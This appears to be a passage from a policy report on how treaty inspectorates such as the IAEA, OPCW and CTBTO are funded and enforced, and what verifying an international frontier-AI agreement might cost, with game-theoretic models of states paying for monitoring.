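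*Self-Organization for Collective Action*, by Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran (2014), varied the price of formal sanctions. Groups voted on whether to pay for a formal scheme, punish each other individually or have no sanctions. Most chose the formal scheme when its penalties were large enough to deter free riding and it cost about a tenth of the gain that cooperation made possible. When it cost more, many groups chose individual punishment instead, which worked surprisingly well when they had voted for it. This is some of the most direct evidence that people respond to the price of an enforcer. It also suggests that cooperation can survive a high price if members have another way to punish.

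These results are less informative about membership, because the group's choice applied to every player. Nobody could stay outside the sanctions and free ride on others' willingness to accept them. Kosfeld and colleagues make the same criticism of several earlier experiments in which players voted on institutions.

### Monitoring outsiders

The experiment by Chávez and colleagues with Chilean fishers and students did let players stay out of the coalition. However, coalition members paid to watch for poaching by outsiders, and the government imposed the sanctions. These payments protected the members' own resource and reduced what outsiders could take, whereas members in McEvoy and Stranlund's model pay for monitoring of their own compliance.

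This may help to explain why the fishers were willing to pay, but not why the students, who played under the same rules, seldom did. One plausible reason is that the fishers make their living from resources that others can overexploit, while the students first met the problem in the experiment. Government negotiators, like the fishers, have experience of the problem, but no government stands above states to punish those that the monitors catch.

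In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with language models, which chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. Some conventional models kept cooperation high, while models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, often cooperated poorly. The models tested are now well behind the best available, and their choices are weak evidence about how governments would behave.

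### Why the formation rates differ

Across the experiments in which players could stay out, people preferred agreements that included everyone, and many gave up money to stop others from free riding. How often a partial agreement formed varied widely. An agreement that needed three of ten students formed 96% of the time when outsiders earned only 7 more than members. In Kosfeld's four-player groups, three volunteers went ahead without the fourth only 23% of the time at the low return.

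Inequality aversion does not explain this difference, because a player needs a slightly higher α (0.48) to reject Kosfeld's three-member enforcer than to reject the three-member agreement among ten students (0.37). The rules are a more likely cause. Kosfeld's volunteers could change their minds after learning that someone had stayed out, any one of them could stop the others from going ahead, and they would all meet again in the next round. The ten students each made one decision, knowing how many had joined, and had no later rounds with the same group in which a refusal might benefit them.

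The experiments also give mixed evidence on whether full membership is realistic. Groups of six that had adopted a threshold of six reached it 95% of the time when every contribution was useful, whereas all twelve players in Detemple and Kosfeld's largest groups volunteered only 2% of the time. Group size is part of the reason. But the groups of six also knew before they joined that there would be no agreement without everyone, so no player could gain by staying out. In the groups of twelve, a player who stayed out would gain 22 points instead of 13 if the other eleven went ahead.

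None of these experiments tests whether a higher price for enforcement brings in more members. In Kosfeld's experiment and its successor, the enforcer cost too little to change the stable size. Players in McEvoy and Stranlund's experiment did not pay an enforcer, and players in Markussen's could not stay out. The member-financed experiment remains the closest test, but its fee rose together with the threshold.

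## How existing treaty organisations pay for verification

Governments have paid for international inspectors since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. They have to renew this funding every year, unlike the players in the experiments.

The IAEA inspects nuclear material in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, a task known as safeguards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and weapons stocks. The nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO) runs a network of sensors that can detect a nuclear explosion. The fourth regime, the Kyoto Protocol, has a Compliance Committee. The IAEA, OPCW and CTBTO rely mainly on assessed contributions, which are compulsory payments that members make according to a formula.

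### One scale, with adjustments

All three organisations start from the scale the United Nations uses to divide its own budget among member states. The scale is based on national income, with reductions for poor and heavily indebted states. According to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, which also uses the scale, no state pays less than 0.001% of the budget for 2025 to 2027, and no least developed country pays more than 0.01%. The United States pays the most, at 22%.

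The OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) leaves the US share at 22% and raises nearly every other member's by 1%, because Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan belong to the UN but have not joined the ban on chemical weapons. If one of them joined, most members would pay slightly less, as in the model with a fixed bill, but the United States would save nothing.

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) raises the top rate to 25% and multiplies most other rates by 0.962. The table applies both formulas to the largest payers. The IAEA amounts are new calculations that omit a small adjustment for safeguards.

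| | UN rate | IAEA base rate | IAEA dues for 2026 | OPCW rate | OPCW dues for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 25.0% | €110m | 22.0% | €17.6m |
| China | 20.0% | 19.2% | €84m | 20.2% | €16.2m |
| Japan | 6.9% | 6.7% | €29m | 7.0% | €5.6m |
| Germany | 5.7% | 5.5% | €24m | 5.8% | €4.6m |
| United Kingdom | 4.0% | 3.8% | €17m | 4.0% | €3.2m |

The 31 members with the smallest contributions owe the OPCW €800 each, less than €25,000 in total. If all 193 members paid equal shares, each would owe about €415,000, which is more than 166 of them currently pay.

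Safeguards account for €172.4 million of the €439.0 million that the IAEA charges its members for 2026. Poorer members used to pay a reduced share of the safeguards cost, an arrangement the agency calls shielding, and 32 other members made up the difference. The agency has been phasing out the reduction for four groups of members. Three groups have lost it completely, and members of the fourth pay 88% of their base rate. If the fourth group follows the same timetable as the others, its reduction will end in 2032. The reduction now saves a state with a base rate of 0.01% only about €2,100 of the roughly €17,200 it would otherwise owe for safeguards.

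A state's contribution does not depend on how much inspection it needs. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept few inspections, yet two of them, the United States and China, pay about 45% of the IAEA's budget. They mostly pay to have other states inspected. In this they resemble the supporters in Ansink and Withagen's model, who pay for others' restraint.

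### Charging the state that has the weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention pay for the OPCW's work according to national income, with one exception. Under Articles IV and V, a state that possesses chemical weapons, or factories for making them, must pay to destroy them and normally also for the inspectors who verify the destruction.

This rule now raises very little money. The OPCW (2024) expected €71,449 from it in 2025, and the OPCW (2025) expects €247,835 in 2026, or 0.3% of a budget of €82.9 million. Most of the work the rule was written for is over, because the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023. The OPCW still spends €33.2 million a year on verification, but much of this pays for inspections of ordinary chemical plants, and all members share that cost.

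The rule puts the cost on the state that causes it, but that state may be unable to pay. Syria joined in 2013, during a civil war, and told the OPCW that it could not afford to destroy its weapons, so other governments paid. The new Syrian authorities have since revealed more weapons, and the 2025 budget decision again relies mainly on voluntary contributions to deal with them. Syria's ordinary dues for 2026 are €4,850. Some other possessor states are also behind on what they owe, and the same decision urges them to settle their arrears immediately. Expecting a bill would also give a government less reason to declare hidden weapons.

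### A monitoring network for a treaty not yet in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. Without waiting for those ratifications, the states that signed it in 1996 set up a preparatory commission to build the treaty's monitoring system, a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories. The commission costs about $130 million a year, which the signatories agreed to fund through assessed contributions on the UN scale.

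Some of the largest payers are therefore states that have prevented the treaty from taking effect. The United States and China have signed it but never ratified it. Russia ratified it, then revoked its ratification in 2023, but remains a signatory. All three receive the network's data, which help governments learn what others are testing. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. In 2001 the US government stopped funding preparations for them but continued to fund the sensors.

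By 26 July 2026, 94 of the CTBTO's 187 signatories had paid that year's dues in full, according to its *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). They included Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Another 27, including China and Russia, had paid in part, and the remaining 66, including the United States, had paid nothing.

A payment missing in July may only be late. Russia, Indonesia and Iraq had each paid only part of their dues in July 2026, but the CTBTO's list for the end of 2025 shows that all three had paid that year's dues in full by then. The United States usually pays international organisations late in the year. But the monitoring stations run continuously and few of their costs can be postponed, so from January the CTBTO must cover those costs from reserves or from what other members have paid.

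### When the largest payers are late

In November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), told members that it was missing a quarter of its annual budget (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, Reuters). In an email to staff, she put much of the blame on the United States, the OPCW's largest contributor. The United States had paid only 20% of its 2026 dues by October, according to Gregory Koblentz, a weapons expert quoted in *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Times of Israel).

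On those figures, the United States still owed about €14 million, roughly two-thirds of the gap. The OPCW had already spent its €8 million reserve, and Dallafior said it would pause operational activities in December, including deployments to Syria. A reserve of that size could cover the dues of any member except the United States and China. To cover a full year without its largest payer, the OPCW would need a reserve more than twice as large, which its members would have to fund in advance.

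The United States has also halted voluntary funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026).

Even when a member eventually pays in full, money that arrives after the year has ended does not make up for the work inspectors missed. The OPCW records it as a surplus, and members decide what to do with it. This surplus was €3.4 million for 2023, and members assigned most of it to building security, computer security and the Syria mission.

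In May, IAEA members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, and the EU (2026) called the increase in unpaid contributions unprecedented. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned in June that it would soon be unable to meet its legal obligations, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a column from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. In the column, John Carlson and John Tilemann blame late payment by the United States and China, and complain that countries that pay on time, such as Japan, South Korea and Australia, are being exploited.

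The IAEA's secretariat has proposed raising the agency's cash reserve to one month of the regular budget, about €37 million, and the EU supports the proposal. The larger reserve would still be less than a third of what members owed.

These sums are trivial for the governments concerned, so inability to pay cannot explain the delays. The State Department had identified two of the agencies facing restrictions as directly advancing US national security (Stricker 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*), so the delays do not show that Washington thinks the inspectors useless either. Grossi offered another explanation in TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. Speaking about the UN as a whole, he said that the United States pays 22–25% and dislikes the institution's direction, so he did not find it illogical for Washington to withhold or delay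 payment, though he added that dues remain an obligation. A large payer can thus use late payment to put pressure on an organisation without leaving it.

### Spending less by agreement

Members can also cut an inspection agency's real income without breaking any rule. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) holds the regular budget at €442.1 million, unchanged in nominal terms from 2025. The secretariat had asked for an increase to match inflation, but members refused, which removed €51 million over two years, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards continues to grow.

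OPCW members approved 210 inspections of chemical plants for 2026 instead of the usual 241. In *Agenda 10(e)*, a statement to the OPCW's executive council, India objected that the frozen budget could have paid for all 241. In the model of a paid enforcer, any cut in audits would make cheating worthwhile. The OPCW can probably cut some inspections before that happens, but nobody has measured how many.

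Assessed contributions provided 58% of the IAEA's total revenue in 2024 (€423.3 million of €724.1 million). Voluntary contributions pay for some of the work that the regular budget does not cover, and the agency lists €159.4 million of such operational activities for 2026. Governments can choose what their voluntary contributions fund, and Carlson and Tilemann warn that this may give them too much influence over an agency that is supposed to be neutral.

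### The penalty for not paying

An IAEA or OPCW member loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' dues. Carlson and Tilemann think this has been enough to prevent prolonged default. But the rule lets a state stay almost two years behind indefinitely. At the 2026 rates, the United States could owe the IAEA nearly €220 million and the OPCW nearly €35 million without losing either vote. The test-ban organisation is stricter and suspends a signatory's vote after one year, although it can make exceptions.

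Losing a vote is also among the heaviest penalties these bodies have for breaking the treaty itself. OPCW members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in April 2021, after Syria had used chemical weapons and given an incomplete account of its stocks, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. This was the first time the OPCW had punished a member this way. Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported that Syria got its vote back on 9 July 2026, after a change of government. The suspension had not removed Assad or uncovered the weapons. Syria could also have lost its vote under the rule on non-payment, by failing to pay about €9,700.

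Other organisations withhold services from members that do not pay. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), which compares 20 international bodies, notes that the International Telecommunication Union stops technical assistance to such members. It also describes how CERN, the European physics laboratory, suspended Greece's fees and kept it as a member during its debt crisis in 2011, when Greece could not afford both the fees and its own research institutes. Neither withholding services nor suspending fees fits the present arrears well, because the United States can afford to pay and an inspectorate has few services that a great power would miss.

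### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's withdrawal

The Kyoto Protocol went further than the three inspectorates, because its penalty was supposed to be proportional to the breach. One branch of its Compliance Committee advised states that were having difficulty, and an enforcement branch could impose consequences. For every tonne by which a state exceeded its 2008–2012 emissions quota, the enforcement branch was to deduct 1.3 tonnes from its quota for the next period, in effect treating the excess as a loan at 30% interest. The branch could also stop a state from selling emission permits.

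The ban on selling permits worked reasonably well. In 2008 the committee suspended Greece from trading because its system for measuring emissions did not meet the rules, and restored its rights within months, after Greece improved the system. It later did the same with Bulgaria, which had surplus permits to sell. The committee only had to withhold access to a market these states wanted to use, without collecting anything from them.

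Deducting from a future quota was a much weaker penalty, because states would negotiate their next quotas themselves, and an offender could ask for a looser one or refuse to accept any. The amendment setting the second period's quotas entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period. The penalty's legal status was also uncertain, because Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment for any procedure with binding consequences, but the parties adopted the compliance rules by an ordinary decision.

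Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to keep its average emissions 6% below their 1990 level. Its quota was about 560 million tonnes a year, and it emitted about 700 million. The excess over five years came to roughly 700 million tonnes, which would have reduced its next quota by about 900 million tonnes. On 12 December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw from the protocol. He said it would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion on permits from other countries to meet its target. That is about C$20 for each excess tonne.

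The Kyoto Protocol allowed any party to leave on a year's notice. Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the quota period ended and well before the compliance committee could rule on whether Canada had met its target. Canada paid nothing, bought no permits for the shortfall and lost no future quota.

Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol is as direct a test as any on record of whether a penalty binds a state that can leave, and the penalty did not bind Canada. Nothing in the protocol made leaving worse for Canada than staying. The other parties did not restrict trade with Canada, though the Montreal Protocol's members might have done so in a similar case. The treaty also did not depend on Canada's membership, because it was already in force and the other parties carried on without Canada.

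Canada left the Kyoto Protocol because of the cost of meeting its emissions target, not the price of verification. The protocol shared a secretariat with its parent climate convention, and the two together had a core budget of roughly €24 million a year, which states divided by the UN scale. Japan and Germany paid the most towards the protocol's part, since the United States had never ratified it. The secretariat could not penalise late payment. Canada's share was less than €1 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of the permits it would have needed to comply.

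The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing emissions targets may have influenced Canada's decision to withdraw. Canada's government had said for years that it would not meet its target, and without a penalty it could have stayed in the treaty while openly violating it. But Canada might have withdrawn anyway, because its environment minister, Peter Kent, complained that the treaty did not bind the United States and China, the two largest emitters.

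Of these states, only Canada gave money as the reason for its exit. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 in a dispute over its nuclear programme, and Russia revoked its test-ban ratification to match the US position. No state has ever left the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Small bills and large stakes

Verification is cheap compared with the activities it covers. Nuclear power stations produce about 2,700 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth €135 billion at an assumed wholesale price of €50 per megawatt-hour. IAEA safeguards cost about 0.13% of that. World chemical sales are about €5 trillion, and the whole OPCW budget is less than two cents for every €1,000 sold. The test-ban network costs about 0.13% of what the nuclear-armed states spend on their nuclear weapons, which the campaign group ICAN put at roughly $100 billion for 2024.

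None of these comparisons is quite the one the theory requires, which is between the fee and a member's surplus from the agreement. Nobody knows what a state gains in euros from a ban on chemical weapons. But if the surplus is anywhere near as large as these industries and arsenals suggest, dues of this size could hardly determine whether a state joins. In the ten-state example, the fee changed the number of members only when it exceeded 2, more than a quarter of the cost of restraint.

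Budgets also leave out the time a chemical company spends preparing for an inspection and the risk that the inspection will expose its secrets. Nor do they include the US programme to destroy chemical weapons, which cost tens of billions of dollars, hundreds of times the OPCW's annual budget. States deciding whether to accept verification may care more about these burdens than about their dues.

### Whether compliance needs enforcement

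In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram and Antonia Chayes came close to arguing that spending on enforcement is unnecessary because states would comply anyway. They argued that states negotiate treaties to suit their interests and then mostly follow them, partly because reassessing the advantages of every obligation would take a lot of work and partly because they accept that they ought to keep agreements. When states fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that large changes take. Punishment remedies none of these, so the Chayeses preferred open reporting, help for states that struggle and ways to settle disputes. Their approach still needs verification but hardly any penalties.

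In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with treaties because their obligations are weak. They based this argument on a treaty's depth, which they measured by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deep treaty offers larger gains from cheating than a shallow one, so it needs larger penalties. If states sign deep treaties only when they can enforce them, and shallow ones otherwise, compliance will be high whether or not enforcement matters.

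All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period complied, nine of them by buying permits (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016). Several eastern European countries met their limits easily because their industries had collapsed after 1990, before the treaty existed. The United States never joined and Canada withdrew, so the states that would have had to do the most were free riding on the others.

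The US destruction of its chemical weapons supports the Chayeses less than it first appears to. The United States complied at enormous expense, eleven years after its final treaty deadline of 2012, and nobody punished it for the delay, which was mostly due to technical difficulties and local opposition to incinerators. But Congress had ordered the destruction of nearly all the stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature, so the treaty required much less of the United States than the cost suggests. Syria's obligation was more clearly deep, because Assad's government wanted to keep its weapons. Syria joined under threat of a US military strike and gave up all the weapons it had declared, but it hid others and went on using chemical weapons.

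Dues provide another test, which neither side used. The obligation to pay is unambiguous, everyone can see who has met it, and the penalty is slight. Most states pay, as the Chayeses would expect. In November 2025, 32 of the OPCW's 193 members (17%) were in arrears. But a year later a quarter of the money was missing. Ambiguity or a lack of means might excuse a small state that owes €800, but neither explains why the largest payer is late. Downs and his colleagues would expect trouble where payments are largest, because those states save most by not paying. But the sums are so small for a rich government that political pressure is at least as likely a motive as saving money.

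Both sides may therefore be right about different members. For most states, these treaties require little that they would not do anyway, and reminders and technical help are enough. Enforcement is a problem with the few that find compliance burdensome. A frontier AI accord would have more such members, because it would restrict states that are competing to build what it limits.

### Membership at another price

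The budgets show how governments divide a bill and who leaves it unpaid. Testing whether the price affected membership would require observing the same treaty at two different prices. The end of shielding at the IAEA is about the closest example in the records. Since the phase-out began, 23 states that are not among the least developed have joined and paid the full safeguards rate from the start. Total membership has grown by 20 in ten years, to 180.

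A higher price did not stop the IAEA from growing, but the difference was tiny for most of these states. They also had other reasons to join, such as the agency's help with cancer treatment and farming. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards whether or not a state belongs to the agency, so a state cannot avoid inspection by staying out.

The ban on biological weapons provides a cruder comparison. It has no inspectors, because talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. It has almost as many members as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has had paid inspectors from the beginning. This is only weak evidence that the cost of inspectors doesn't affect membership, because the two treaties ban different weapons and require different sacrifices, and nearly every state belongs to both, which left little room for membership to differ. The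 US objections in 2001 concerned commercial and military secrets and doubts about whether inspections would catch cheats, not the dues.

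## What verifying an AI agreement would cost, and models of whether states would pay

To verify a frontier AI agreement, inspectors would have to find out what data centres are computing. This is hard to tell from outside, and the owner may treat it as a commercial or military secret. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on such computing but could within a few years with serious effort. It says states might have to give up money, security, time and computing speed for greater certainty. Its summary gives no figures for any of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six verification methods, and its summary explains what each requires but not how much it would cost.

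These sources therefore do not support a total budget, but they do show which costs an agency's accounts would miss.

| Cost | What causes it | When it arises | Visible in an agency's budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and an agency | Site visits, chip counts, cameras, tracking chips from the factory | Every year | Yes |
| Verification hardware | Devices in or near AI chips | With each new installation | Only if the agency buys it |
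| A jointly trusted data centre | Building, guarding and running it | Once, then every year | Yes |
| Slower computation | Checks, and limits on connections between chips | Continuously | No |
| Exposure of secrets | Access to buildings, code and models | Whenever a check reveals too much | No |

### Inspectors, equipment and a shared data centre

Physical inspections could begin almost at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. The number of inspectors needed would depend on the number of sites, which could be large. If developers can spread the training of one model across many small data centres, inspectors would have to cover those too. Both Scher and Thiergart's report and the Oxford report allow for this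 possibility.

Sampling would keep inspections manageable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check only randomly chosen chips or racks, and treats fuller inspections as a long-term goal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, is stricter. Verification under it would probably require some combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and security features on the chips, and owners would have to switch off any hardware that these measures cannot check well enough.

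Interviews and whistleblower protections need little preparation and no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

Verification hardware could be built into AI chips or kept separate from them. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed check on private data and see only the result. Adding new features to chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design and sell a new generation. Separate devices, such as taps on the network between chips, could be ready sooner. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce them in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one version, which owners could then fit to existing chips. Both estimates cover only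 time. The Oxford report says the cost of its network-based scheme at full scale is still an open question.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a secure processor that would accompany each AI chip and report on, or restrict, what it computes. Rival states might each insist on supplying their own version, and a device would then need both. The paper suggests that the idea would still be workable if this raised the added cost from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price, though these figures are illustrations, not estimates. If the true figure were 5%, equipping €1.7 billion worth of chips would cost €85 million, about as much as the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, spends in a year.

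Testing the devices could cost much less than making them. Aarne and Petrie propose examining one in every thousand. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Examining three in every thousand would raise the chance to 95%. Even if the tests destroyed every device examined, the loss would be 0.3% of production.

Inspectors also need somewhere to check the records that data centres hand over. In the Oxford scheme, a data centre issues a short code derived from its data, which reveals nothing about the data but can later prove that nobody has altered them. The rivals then run their checks in a neutral data centre that they build and guard together, where neither can see the other's data. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running part of the declared work there, though they think it would be hard to build a facility that both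 sides trust. The cost would depend on how much work is repeated, since re-running 1% of it would require roughly 1% as much computing power as the data centres under inspection.

### Costs that no budget shows

Some verification methods also slow down permitted work. Scher and Thiergart describe one that divides chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups can still answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Permitted work that needs fast connections between groups would also slow down. In the basic model, the value of the permitted work lost this way is part of the enforcement fee x, although nobody pays it to the enforcer. The value of work the accord bans is part of c, the cost of restraint.

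The largest drawback of verification may be that it exposes secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the inspected state. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) applies this argument to AI. The problem is worst when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and when it is used throughout the economy, and both are true of AI in general. Katzke and Futerman expect fewer difficulties with an agreement limited to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, because a project to build it would stand out from ordinary uses of AI and no economy depends on it yet.

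States can expose fewer secrets by keeping military computing away from the sites that inspectors visit, or by using confidential checks instead of direct access to code. Both cost money, so spending less on verification could expose more secrets.

### Two governments and a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks when two rivals would pay to verify a pause in frontier AI. One leads and the other is six months behind. In his main example, they plan to stop improving their systems for 36 months while continuing safety research. At each review date, they play a game with four steps:

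1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, each government pays for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each government pauses or secretly advances.
4. If only one advances, monitoring may discover it. The other government can then restart its own programme, which turns the secret advance into an open race. If the discovery comes too late, the advance succeeds.

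A government's payoff depends on whether it survives, how much strategic control it has and what it spends. In the example, survival is worth 1 and full strategic control adds 4. Rivals share control equally if they both pause or both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A catastrophe eliminates the value of survival and control, but governments still bear the costs.

| Outcome for one government | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
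|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances and the other responds too late (T) | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause (C) | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Contested race: both advance (R) | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the other advances (S) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoners' dilemma, so both race and receive 1.0 instead of 2.5.

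Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each government than a race. Of this, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower spending. Neither government will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because if it cost more than that, the government would do better by refusing the agreement and racing. This is the surplus test from the environmental models, with C − R as each government's surplus.

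### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Monitoring at level m discovers a secret advance at an average rate of m per month. The other government has w months in which a discovery still helps it, which Gan calls the response window. The chance that a secret advance goes undiscovered for the whole window is e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. A government considering a secret advance while the other pauses therefore expects

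e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

It has already paid for the monitoring, so that cost does not affect its choice. It complies if this expected payoff is no larger than C, which requires

e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R)/(T − R)

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 1.5/2.2, or about 0.68. The chance of discovery must therefore be at least 32%. Taking natural logarithms gives the monitoring threshold:

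m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w

The response window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so m must be at least 0.032. In the example, one unit of m costs each government 27, so this much monitoring costs each 0.86. Each government is left with 1.64, which is more than the 1.0 it would get from a race, so both are willing to pay.

A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make a secret advance unprofitable, but a government that miscalculates and tries anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, m would have to be 0.19, which would cost each government 5.2, more than three times what either is willing to pay.

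### Why the agreement has a clock

The response window is the time the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader. At first this is 12 months, although the follower is only six months behind, because its progress slows as the gap closes. Most of that progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less and less left to learn.

During the pause, both governments' AI systems stay as they are, but their stock of computing power continues to double every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, but a secret project that starts late in the pause still catches up faster than one that starts early because it has more computing power. The leader then has less time to respond, so deterring the follower takes more monitoring.

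| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost to each government | Payoff after paying | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

The cost reaches the limit of 1.5 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. More monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for it.

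The end date depends heavily on the price of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last through month 31.8, when too little of the pause would remain for a secret project to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. The end date also depends on how long the leader would need to restart its programme. If it needed two months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

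Governments could also make the agreement last longer by making cooperation safer. If the follower matched the leader's safety research, Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe under cooperation would fall by about a third. Cheating would then be less attractive relative to cooperation, so the agreement would last until month 25.5.

Gan leaves the exposure of secrets out of the game, but it is easy to add. Suppose each government loses secrets worth 0.3 by accepting inspections, whether or not anyone cheats. Each would then pay at most 1.2 for monitoring, and the agreement would end at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the secrets were worth 0.7, each government would pay at most 0.8, and the agreement could not begin because the monitoring needed at the start costs 0.86.

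### How much weight the date can bear

The end date comes from assumed payoffs and an assumed price of monitoring, and Gan says it is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The price matters especially because, at the start of the pause, monitoring uses up 57% of what each government gains by avoiding a race. Existing inspectorates cost a tiny fraction of the value of the industries they inspect. If AI inspectors were similarly cheap, their cost alone would not end the agreement before the scheduled restart. An early end is therefore a more serious problem if verification also reveals governments' secrets or slows their computing.

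The model may also overstate what a breakout achieves. In the model, the leader loses its position once the follower overtakes the paused system. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that never discovers the breakout and restarts on schedule at month 36 still reaches the most advanced level first, less than four months after restarting. The breakout payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Gan acknowledges this and suggests that a government might use such a lead before either side reaches the most advanced level.

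Other assumptions may make the agreement look more durable than it is. The leader could cheat too, and Gan fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months. If that time also shrinks as computing power grows, the agreement may end at month 12.4. The end date also depends on how evenly matched the rivals are. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the assumed price the agreement could not begin.

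Monitoring in the model never raises a false alarm. A false accusation costs an innocent member a fine in the environmental model, but in an AI agreement it could restart the race. If false alarms occurred once every hundred months on average, a 36-month pause would have a 30% chance of at least one. Governments would probably investigate before restarting, but investigating would use up part of the response window.

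On the other hand, Gan considers one review date at a time, and governments that expected to renew the agreement repeatedly would have more to lose by cheating. They could also make the response window shrink more slowly by limiting chip production, since it shrinks only because computing power grows. Inspectors would then have to watch chip factories as well as data centres.

### Whether the danger of a race makes enforcement unnecessary

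Katzke and Futerman argue that states need much less enforcement than a prisoners' dilemma implies. They start from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race for superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. These beliefs also imply three dangers. A rival that expected to lose might attack before the leader finished. The winner might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Even if the system stayed under control, it would give a few people overwhelming power over their own country.

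A government that accepts this reasoning would rather have mutual restraint than win. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. They give illustrative payoffs of 10 to each side if both cooperate and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table matches the text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair.)

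With these payoffs, cooperation would need little trust. If a government believes its rival will comply with probability q, cooperating is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so cooperating is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Cheap and imperfect verification could provide that much confidence. Fines would be unnecessary, because neither government gains by cheating if its rival complies.

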